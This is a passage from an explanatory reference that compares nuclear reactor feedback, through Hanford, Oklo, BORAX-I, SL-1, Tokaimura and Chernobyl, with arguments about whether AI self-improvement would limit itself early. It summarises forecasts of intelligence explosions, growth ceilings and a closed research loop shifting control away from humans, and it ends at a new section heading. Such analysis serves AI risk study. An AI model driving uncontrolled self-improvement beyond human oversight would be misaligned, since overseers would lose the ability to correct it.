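Earlier reactors also produced xenon, but their flux was too low for anyone to notice the poisoning. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* lists a design output of 250,000 kilowatts for the Hanford reactor and 1,000 for its predecessor at Oak Ridge. At low flux the amount of xenon is proportional to power, so poisoning that was negligible at Oak Ridge was enough to stop the reaction at Hanford.

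The remedy was more fuel. The design called for uranium in 1,500 tubes, but DuPont's engineers had installed about a third more tubes. Some scientists had complained that this was too cautious, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Each addition of fuel made the next shutdown slower, and power finally held steady with around 1,950 tubes in use, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*. Hanford's own history, *Projects & Facilities*, reports that crews filled all 504 spare tubes. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

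The extra fuel raised k by more than xenon could lower it, though the xenon remained. Xenon poisoning has an upper limit, so beyond that point higher power could not add much more of it. Nobody could have kept the reactor running with only the original 1,500 tubes.

### The natural reactors at Oklo

In June 1972 a French enrichment plant received uranium with slightly too little uranium-235. Investigators traced it to the Oklo mine in Gabon, where uranium-235 made up 0.600 per cent of the uranium in some of the ore, instead of the normal 0.7202 per cent. The missing uranium-235 had split in a natural chain reaction. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014) dates the reaction to about 1.95 billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so natural uranium then contained about 3.5 per cent uranium-235, as much as modern reactor fuel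 does.

The reactors were lenses of rich ore, typically ten metres across and less than a metre thick. Groundwater acted as the moderator. In 1977 Yuri Petrov suggested that the reactors regulated themselves by boiling this water away. Without a moderator, the reaction would stop until the rock cooled and water seeped back in.

The timing comes from xenon trapped in the minerals. Stable xenon isotopes form from parent isotopes that decay at very different rates, such as tellurium-134, with a half-life of 0.7 hours, and tellurium-132, with a half-life of 78 hours. The mixture of xenon isotopes in the rock therefore depends on how long the reactor was off between bursts. From measurements in one reactor zone, Alexander Meshik and colleagues calculated that the reactor ran for half an hour, then shut off for two and a half hours. Davis and colleagues assume that this cycle was typical of the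 other zones. They also report that three of the zones operated for 100,000 to 300,000 years. If the cycle stayed the same throughout, each went through hundreds of millions of cycles.

The evidence that Oklo regulated itself is stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern of operation. Most early work assumed steady operation, and *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor* concludes that the loss of water probably held k at 1. Xenon-135 played almost no part, because at the average neutron flux of about 10⁸, the equation above gives a poisoning of about a hundred-thousandth of its maximum.

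Power was very low. *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants Part 1* puts the total energy at 15,000 megawatt-years, or an average of 25 kilowatts over an assumed 600,000 years, and *Fundamental constants* (2024) gives a range of 10 to 50 kilowatts. Even at that power, the reaction split nearly six tonnes of uranium-235. Water returned every few hours and lifted the limit imposed by steam, but nothing replaced the fuel.

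The same kind of cycle has occurred by accident in industry. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, describe a vessel of uranium solution in a Siberian plant that went critical on 30 January 1963. The first burst threw some of the solution into nearby pipes, which stopped the reaction. When the solution drained back and cooled, another burst followed. Nine bursts occurred in about ten hours, each weaker than the last, until workers partly drained the vessel.

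### BORAX-I and SL-1

Oklo's rock survived each burst. Two small American reactors did not survive theirs, although feedback ended the reaction in both.

Engineers had used BORAX-I, a water-moderated test reactor in Idaho, to show that boiling would end a surge in power. On 22 July 1954 they gave it one last, larger surge before dismantling it. They expected a release of 80 megajoules, enough to melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates. When they ejected the central control rod, power grew by a factor of 2.7 every 2.6 milliseconds, to a peak of about 19,000 megawatts. The surge released 135 megajoules, nearly 70 per cent more than expected. The chain reaction had already ended when a steam explosion tore the core apart, burst the tank and threw the one-tonne control-rod mechanism about nine metres into the air.

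While SL-1, a three-megawatt reactor at the same site, was shut down for maintenance on 3 January 1961, one of its crew of three apparently pulled the central control rod out by hand. Power reached about 20,000 megawatts before expanding materials and steam stopped the reaction. The reaction released 133 megajoules, about as much energy as burning four litres of petrol. That was enough to drive the water upwards and lift the reactor vessel nearly three metres. Two of the men died at once and the third about two hours later.

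A test in Idaho on 5 November 1962 showed how abruptly a safe power surge can become destructive. Two earlier tests of the same type of core, Spert, had bent some fuel plates and melted a little of the fuel, but their results gave no indication that going further would be dangerous. In the third test the engineers made power grow somewhat faster. The pulse closely followed their predictions and ended itself after releasing 30.7 megajoules, but it melted about a third of the fuel. Some 15 milliseconds later the molten metal flashed the surrounding water into steam, and the explosion destroyed the core. The damage came from a separate process that began only once the fuel was hot enough and that the feedback could not affect.

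### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent. The rules limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and required narrow storage columns, from which too many neutrons would escape to sustain a chain reaction. To save time, the workers poured the batches into a wide vessel instead. During the seventh batch, with about 16.6 kilograms of uranium in the vessel, the solution went critical. The power stayed tiny for almost the whole accident.

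The radiation doses suggest that the solution passed prompt critical. In uranium solutions, heat and gas bubbles lower the density and cut off a surge very quickly. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate the first burst at 4 to 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions, only 2 or 3 per cent of the eventual total of 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The reaction then settled to a nearly steady level, and over the next 17 hours its power fell by only about half. The whole accident released about 20 kilowatt-hours, an average of one kilowatt over 20 hours.

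Two of the three workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. Both had been pouring the solution and were beside the vessel when the first burst occurred. Officials evacuated about 200 nearby residents.

People also had to stop the reaction. The vessel stood in a jacket of cooling water, which reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution. Teams working in short shifts opened the pipes from outside the building and drained part of the water. Power fell to a quarter and levelled off again. They then forced out the rest of the water with argon gas, which ended the reaction. Boric acid then kept the solution subcritical. The plant had been licensed on the assumption that a criticality accident was not credible, so the site had no neutron detectors and had to borrow them.

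### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the main feedback was positive, whereas in every accident discussed so far the reaction produced a negative feedback that limited it.

How steam affected reactivity in this graphite-moderated reactor depended on the age of the fuel. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the cooling water would have removed about two dollars of reactivity from a core with fresh fuel but added four to five dollars to one in ordinary use. A new core contained extra absorbers, which the designers allowed operators to take out as the fuel burned. In normal operation, other effects still outweighed the effect of steam, so a rise in power lowered reactivity overall.

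Xenon helped remove that protection. The crew had run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours before a planned test, and as they reduced it further, power collapsed to 30 megawatts. The iodine from earlier operation kept producing xenon, and few neutrons remained to burn it away. To keep the reaction going, the operators withdrew most of the control rods. With fewer rods in the core, the steam feedback became more strongly positive, until it outweighed all the negative effects combined. The operators knew they needed a minimum number of rods to keep power evenly spread, but not that the same minimum protected them from a runaway. The instrument that calculated the rod count took 10 to 15 minutes to update.

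During the test the coolant pumps slowed, more water boiled, and reactivity rose. The operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, but at first this raised reactivity further at the bottom of the core. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached beneath it, with water below the graphite. As the rods entered from above, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. Xenon had poisoned the middle of the core so heavily that the top and bottom behaved almost as separate reactors, so a rise at the bottom alone was dangerous. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Staff at another Soviet plant had discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could raise reactivity, but the designers had never corrected the fault.

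Which of these effects mattered most is still open to argument. The IAEA thought the shutdown attempt may well have been decisive, while *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* emphasises the loss of coolant pressure and the positive steam feedback. The paper also finds that xenon had no influence during the surge. The surge was over within seconds, far too quickly for the amount of xenon to change. Xenon had contributed earlier, when the operators withdrew the rods to compensate for it.

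### Four properties of a feedback

The **sign** of a feedback is positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it opposes one. The sign can change with the state of the reactor, as it did when Chernobyl's fuel aged, or with time, as it does in the day after xenon starts to burn away. A feedback that is negative on average can therefore still be positive when the reaction needs to be limited.

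**Strength** is how much reactivity the feedback removes for a given rise in power or energy. To stop the reaction, the feedback must remove more than the surplus reactivity. At Hanford, adding a third more fuel provided enough surplus to keep the reaction going. Preventing harm is a separate and often stricter requirement, because the feedback must stop the reaction before something breaks or someone receives a lethal dose.

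A delay in feedback matters more when the reaction is faster. If power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time T, it grows by a factor of e^(d/T) before a feedback with delay d begins to act. A delay of 15 milliseconds would allow a 300-fold rise if T were 2.6 milliseconds, as in BORAX-I, but would make no practical difference if T were an hour.

The last property is **what, if anything, can undo the limit**. Water returned to Oklo without help, the xenon at Hanford decayed within days, and crews can refuel a depleted reactor if they have the fuel. A limit that people could remove lasts only until someone has both the means and a reason to remove it.

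These four properties are also the tests for any proposed limit on a runaway in AI research.

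## The case that AI growth will limit itself early

Writers who expect AI growth to limit itself early usually make several arguments: that fast growth of almost any kind eventually levels off, that any one of several separate limits could slow AI research, and that earlier technologies also helped improve themselves without causing runaway growth. In reactor terms, they expect strong negative feedback to act before AI systems become far more capable than the people who now build them.

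### Growth that levels off

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) sets out the argument most fully. It defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This requires extraordinary growth. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. People who predict an intelligence explosion therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

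World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The singularity hypothesis needs fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude. Fast growth today is not enough to show that it will, so Thorstad asks the hypothesis's defenders to show why nothing would slow it on the way.

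### Limits that could slow the loop

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Thorstad grants that AI would avoid one cause of the slowdown, the growing amount that human researchers must learn before they can contribute.

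Bottlenecks are a separate limit on growth. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) gives an example from software engineering, where writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work before AI took it on. Even instantaneous coding would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast if deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result took as long as before.

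Physics and money also impose limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Some limits may also be mathematical. A commenter on the forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* pointed out that circuit design and memory management involve problems that no known method solves quickly in every case, so further improvements might become steeply harder. The commenter conceded that the cases engineers meet in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

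Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. That contrast comes partly from how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds.

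François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, argued in a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that improving one part of an interdependent system turns another part into the bottleneck. He imagined a device whose engine pushes harder the more the device accelerates. Air resistance would still limit its speed, and without air something else would, such as the speed of light. In research, Chollet expects friction from communication among growing numbers of researchers, the amount a newcomer must learn, and the rising cost of experiments once people have run the cheap ones.

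### Earlier technologies that improved themselves

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would rapidly improve a set of tools by using them on one another, keep the results to itself and become strong enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thought the American engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools didn't seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

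Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled through time to see modern software. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users, and a small team cannot supply them all. Hanson saw no reason why a single AI should do better. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work, and thought this helped explain why Engelbart's team failed where human brains had succeeded.

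Hanson's argument is mainly a case against one small group getting far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker against runaway growth in the field as a whole, because Hanson accepted that up to three bursts of mutual improvement had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An AI company can also run thousands of copies of a model, each testing small improvements, so something like Hanson's large community might now exist within a single firm.

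Chollet's example is science. It produces technology, such as computers and the internet, that speeds up science, yet scientific progress has not exploded. Chollet cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. The significance of each period's discoveries stayed roughly flat, while the number of researchers and their computing power grew exponentially.

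Chollet offers this as an intuition, not a proof, and part of his explanation weakens it. He suggests that society adjusts research spending to keep progress linear because people expect linear progress. If so, the linear trend partly reflects how much research people chose to fund, and is a poor guide to what would happen if researchers became nearly free.

A simple model shows what is missing. Let P be progress so far, and suppose the effort needed for each further step grows as e^(kP). If progress also increases the available effort, as e^(aP), then in suitable units

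dP/dt = e^((a − k)P).

Progress slows if a is smaller than k, stays linear if they are equal, and accelerates if a is larger. Chollet's friction corresponds to k. In human science, much of the extra effort came from population growth and larger budgets, but in AI research it could come from the loop itself, which would raise a. The history of science is therefore better evidence about k than about a.

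### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises limits outside the laboratory. By "normal" they mean a technology that can still transform the world, as electricity did. But a new AI method matters to the economy only after companies build products with it, people adopt those products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan describes factory owners who tried to replace steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. The benefits came after they had reorganised factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too. They reject fast-takeoff scenarios, but they do not claim that AI progress will stop.

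Most of these limits slow the effects of AI but only weakly slow AI research. Narayanan points out that a new medical treatment needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and that no amount of computing removes that wait. A new AI training method needs no such trial. Slow adoption could still leave the research loop short of money, since, as Cunningham and colleagues note, economic output helps pay for more compute.

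Narayanan does expect people to remain a bottleneck inside the lab. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over whatever tasks people understand well enough to specify, while humans keep the hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. Narayanan also warns that ideas become more alike when everyone uses similar models, so collective progress could slow even as each researcher gets more done.

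Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In 2025 he expected it to follow the slow patterns of the past, according to remarks quoted by the publisher O'Reilly. In July 2026 he defended the normal-technology framework only "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". According to the September note, a fully closed research loop could also upset the balance of control between humans and AI, which makes it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or amounts of compute. Narayanan still thinks external bottlenecks would keep such a loop from leading automatically to superintelligence.

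### Counterparts in a reactor

Diminishing returns, exhausted compute and coordination costs each have a rough counterpart in a reactor. The pairings below are this reference's own comparison.

| Proposed limit on AI research | Closest reactor counterpart | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Fuel temperature effect | Fuel regains its reactivity as it cools, but easy discoveries do not come back. |
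| Exhausted compute | Limits on fuel and cooling | Research does not consume chips as fission consumes uranium. |
| Coordination costs | Absorbing by-products such as xenon-135 | Xenon builds up over hours and has a known maximum effect, while coordination costs start at once and have no known ceiling. |

Slow adoption of AI is more like a shortage of power lines than anything in the reactor core. Such a shortage restricts the use of electricity without changing k, the neutron multiplication factor.

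### Why an eventual end need not be an early one

No physical process grows forever, but that does not establish when AI growth would slow or how far it would get first. Thorstad's own example of population shows how much growth can follow the peak in the growth rate. The world gained 2.4 billion people between 1900 and 1975, and the percentage growth rate had peaked by then. The projection Thorstad cites has the population growing by another 7 billion before it levels off.

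Computer chips are harder to reconcile with an early limit. According to Thorstad, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yet the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33 million-fold increase (some 25 doublings), because companies kept putting more people and money into research.

Thorstad could accept both examples. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but argues that they compound over many cycles of self-improvement. His case is therefore stronger against growth through many orders of magnitude than against the next few steps. He also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a long run of growth from a single moment in the history of computing. It would be just as weak to infer that growth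 will end early because all growth ends eventually.

Whether any one limit is enough depends on what it has to prevent. A bottleneck in a tenth of the work can prevent endless acceleration and still allow research to go ten times faster, which would fit a decade's work into a year. Researchers would also have strong reason to work on the bottleneck. If AI made nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster, the whole would go about nine times faster, and the untouched tenth would take up 92 per cent of the remaining time. Halving the time that tenth takes would raise the overall speedup to about seventeen times.

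Having several limits makes it more likely that at least one acts early. If three limits each had an independent 30 per cent chance of acting early, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one did. These figures are illustrative, and independence is doubtful because a more capable AI might ease all three limits together by finding better algorithms, designing better chips and organising research more efficiently. If either all three limits acted early or none did, the chance would be only 30 per cent.

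So far, the limits have not prevented AI from speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the estimate because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, the pace of research can double once while remaining well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Such a doubling would still weaken the parallel with Engelbart's team, whose tools did little to speed up their own improvement.

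One can doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect a great deal of progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to advance very fast compared with nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

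## The case that the limits lie too high to help

Some writers accept that a runaway in AI research would eventually end, but expect it to end too late to matter. AI systems could become far more capable than people, or improve faster than people can respond, long before any limit took hold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes this point in an imaginary dialogue on the website If Anyone Builds It, beside the account of Chicago Pile-1. The dialogue is set in a world where nobody understands uranium. Simplicio argues that stacking more bricks must be safe because no real process grows to infinity. Salviati answers that a supernova can't get infinitely hot and a bullet can't go infinitely fast, yet both can kill: "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low." When Simplicio objects that scientists can't agree where the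 danger begins, Salviati says this is more reason to worry, because it means they don't yet understand the process.

Salviati is right that a limit can be too high to help, as when a TRIGA pulse ends itself only after the fuel has passed its safe temperature. But the dialogue doesn't show that any particular limit is high, and the real pile may have had a low one. More than 99 per cent of its uranium was uranium-238, which captures more neutrons as it warms. A temperature coefficient of −1 × 10⁻⁵ per °C is at the weak end of the usual range for water reactors, but even that would have cancelled the pile's surplus reactivity of 0.0006 after 60 °C of warming. The argument about AI also depends on estimates of how high the limits are.

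### Where growth could stop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six ceilings at which a self-improving AI might level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Resources set another ceiling, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow.

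Two more ceilings come from the current approach to building AI. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and other algorithms may be able to do much more than the best possible neural network with the same compute. Training data could also limit AI, since it lacks much of what people know but never put into words. Finally, flaws in the starting system could stall progress before it reached any of the other ceilings.

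The first two of these ceilings are too high to offer any protection, but bad data or a flawed starting system could stop growth early. Ord criticises the common assumption that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, which leads people to imagine the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The limits of silicon chips and neural networks, however, would last only until someone found a better alternative, and an AI doing AI research would be looking for one.

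The standard economic models can't show whether there is a plateau, because in them diminishing returns, however strong, can slow growth but never stop it. Ord attributes this to the models' simple equations and notes that slightly more flexible ones easily produce a plateau.

### How much room researchers estimate

The fullest set of figures comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It measures the remaining room for progress in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute that would give the same result if software had not improved. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twelve orders of magnitude is a trillionfold increase.

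The software estimate starts from a comparison with human learning. The note assumes that a human brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought projected that a model of that generation would take 10²⁹ calculations to train. If such a model were about as capable as a person, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, so efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude before it even matched the brain's.

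Better algorithms could probably outdo the brain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the room for improvement beyond it at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. One reason is that people learn from very little data. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that if the rules for training AI models efficiently also apply to brains, a brain should learn from about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. People also spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Adding the two steps gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude for software, with a midpoint of 12.

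For chips, Forethought uses an estimate that current technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, or roughly two orders of magnitude. The physical limit is much higher. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly six orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10¹³. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed even that.

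The number of chips could also grow. AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that their share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine.

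| Source of growth | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with solar power on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) converts these figures into jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two such jumps took models from writing grammatical but mostly meaningless text to answering sophisticated questions about science and law. If effective compute continues to raise capability as it has so far, software alone has room for about four more jumps, chip technology for two, and chip production for two to five.

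Software also has room for many years of improvement at ordinary rates. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A reduction of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one.

The larger totals matter less for a sudden runaway. Twenty of the 32 orders of magnitude come from hardware, and chip factories take years to build. A runaway lasting only a few months would have to rely almost entirely on the twelve from software.

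### A decade of progress in a year

AI research could become dangerously fast without any intelligence explosion. Let A(t) be the level AI would reach at time t if only humans did the research. If AI made the research ten times as fast throughout, the level would be A(10t). As Ord points out, the curve would keep its basic shape, but every year would bring a decade of progress.

Such a pace would also widen the gaps between competitors. A company three months behind the leader would trail by what is now two and a half years of progress. Ord adds that each new model might improve on the last by much more, which would leave society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause.

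MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up with the technology. It would be as if technology had advanced at its actual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

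This comparison assumes that all technology speeds up, which faster AI research would not guarantee. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that AI might improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but questions whether a large supply of highly skilled AI workers could produce radically new technologies within a couple of years. If other technologies advanced more slowly than AI, some of the pressures that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would ease, though this would help less with testing and regulating AI itself.

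A tenfold speed-up is also a lot to assume. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute and half to better software. If compute kept growing at its present rate, software would have to improve 19 times as fast as now for total progress to be ten times as fast.

The height of the limits matters even if progress speeds up, because a decade of progress can fit into a year only if the limits are at least that far away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of such growth would span ten orders of magnitude. If only three remained, progress at ten times the present pace would exhaust them in less than four months.

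### Whether the practical limits are as high

The estimates above mostly describe what physics would permit, and Forethought says that progress could slow long before reaching those limits because of diminishing returns or regulation. Current chip technology, for example, has room for a 200-fold improvement, while Landauer's limit allows about 3-million-fold. To get beyond 200-fold, researchers would have to find a replacement for today's technology.

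Software may have similar obstacles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some improvements work well only in large models. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. If compute stopped growing, some software improvements might stay out of reach. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before reaching physical limits.

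The twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute might also improve AI much more in some subjects than in others. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord argues that, with today's methods, even unlimited effective compute might not bring success in areas where nobody has a clean way to score the results.

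The evidence for the twelve is weak too. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one commenter asked why they had allowed for a gain of 3 to 30 times from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, rather than 300 or 3 million times. Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how software might surpass the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results.

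Another commenter added up the component estimates and found that the upper end for room beyond the brain should have been 14 orders of magnitude. The paper had calculated 12, then cut it to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high. Davidson acknowledged the error and tried an upper end of 16. This hardly changed the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, but it raised the chance of fitting in more than ten years from about 15 per cent to about 25 per cent.

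Past gains are of little help in judging these numbers. Davidson doubted the high end because measured gains in training efficiency had rarely gone much beyond two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI had reported a gain of that size for GPT-2 over three years. But a commenter replied that such figures measure how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old ability, and that there is probably less room for improvement in this than in reaching new abilities. The commenter also pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson conceded that the first point weakened his argument, but thought transistors had started much further behind what evolution had produced.

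Weak evidence doesn't make a low limit any more likely. The commenter who challenged Davidson most strongly asked why the room below the limit couldn't be far larger. The limit could be low or high, and that uncertainty is as much a problem for anyone who relies on a low limit for safety as for anyone who is confident of a high one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a distant ceiling is informative even if growth stops before reaching it. If growth is equally likely to stop at any doubling between the start and the ceiling, a higher ceiling means more growth on average. With a ceiling twelve orders of magnitude up, or about 40 doublings, growth would then stop after 20 doublings on average, which is still a millionfold improvement.

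That conclusion depends heavily on treating every stopping point as equally likely. Suppose instead that growth has a 10 per cent chance of stopping before it completes each doubling. Growth would then last about nine doublings on average, and raising the ceiling from 40 doublings to 80 would add less than a fifth of a doubling to that average. Under this assumption the physical limits hardly matter, because growth nearly always stops for some other reason first.

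Nine doublings of software could still make AI research very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that after AI fully automates AI research, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if research returns stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. Software would have to improve only about 360-fold, which is just under nine doublings. If growth followed that path until it stalled, the chance of completing nine doublings would be about 78 per cent if every stopping point were equally likely, and 39 per cent if each doubling carried a one-in-ten risk of stopping.

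## The case that growth will come in bursts that end themselves

AI research might pass the threshold at which progress feeds on itself, speed up sharply, and then slow down because the easy gains have gone. Hanson gave an early version of this view in 2008, when he remarked that bursts of mutual improvement between tools usually run out quickly. The recent versions are mathematical models, and in several of them AI becomes far more capable before the burst ends.

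### Three shapes of limited growth

Limited growth can take three different shapes. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems and k for a constant that sets the pace of growth (here k is not a reactor's multiplication factor). A standard economic model is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where r describes how the pace depends on the level already reached. If r is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. Take r = ½, with A starting at 1 and k at 2 per year. After t years A is then (1 + t)², so it reaches 100 after 9 years and 10,000 after 99. The growth rate falls from 200 per cent a year to 20 per cent and then to 2 per cent, yet A eventually passes any level one cares to name.

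A cap on how fast A grows, by contrast, puts no ceiling on A itself. If A can never grow by more than a fixed percentage a month, a runaway settles into exponential growth at that rate. If the cap is on the absolute gain per month, A grows in a straight line instead. Capped growth can also be fast, since one doubling a month multiplies A by 4,096 in a year.

A true plateau needs a brake that strengthens faster than A grows:

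dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats this as the simplest of a large family of models in which growth levels off once a slowing term that starts near zero catches up with the growth term. The slowing might come from a lack of room to improve as AI nears some optimum, or from the strain of managing a larger and more complex system, which could stop growth long before any optimum.

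### Capability as energy, progress as power

The plateau equation can also be written as

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

which has the same form as the equation for the energy of a reactor pulse. Capability takes the place of the energy released so far, and the plateau K takes the place of the pulse's total energy. The pace of progress, dA/dt, takes the place of power.

In this analogy, the reactor's power corresponds to the speed of AI progress, and the fuel's temperature corresponds to capability. In the $3 pulse that Barros and colleagues calculated, power is almost back to zero about 0.05 seconds after the peak, but the fuel stays about 280 °C hotter than it started because the model includes no cooling. An AI burst of the same shape would end with slow progress but still highly capable systems.

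Trained models and known methods do not dissipate like the heat in a real reactor. The gains from an AI burst would therefore last, and time alone would not make another burst possible.

The match also shows that a burst can be faster without ending higher. Growth is fastest halfway to the plateau, at a rate of kK/4, so doubling k doubles the maximum rate without changing the final level. A shorter generation time has the same effect on a pulse.

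But the pulse equation assumes that reactivity falls in proportion to the energy released. Ravnik lists this assumption, and reactor experiments can check it. Nobody has shown that the growth rate of AI falls in proportion to capability, or measured K, so the equation gives no reason to expect the self-ending burst it describes.

### Burtsev's rising and falling R

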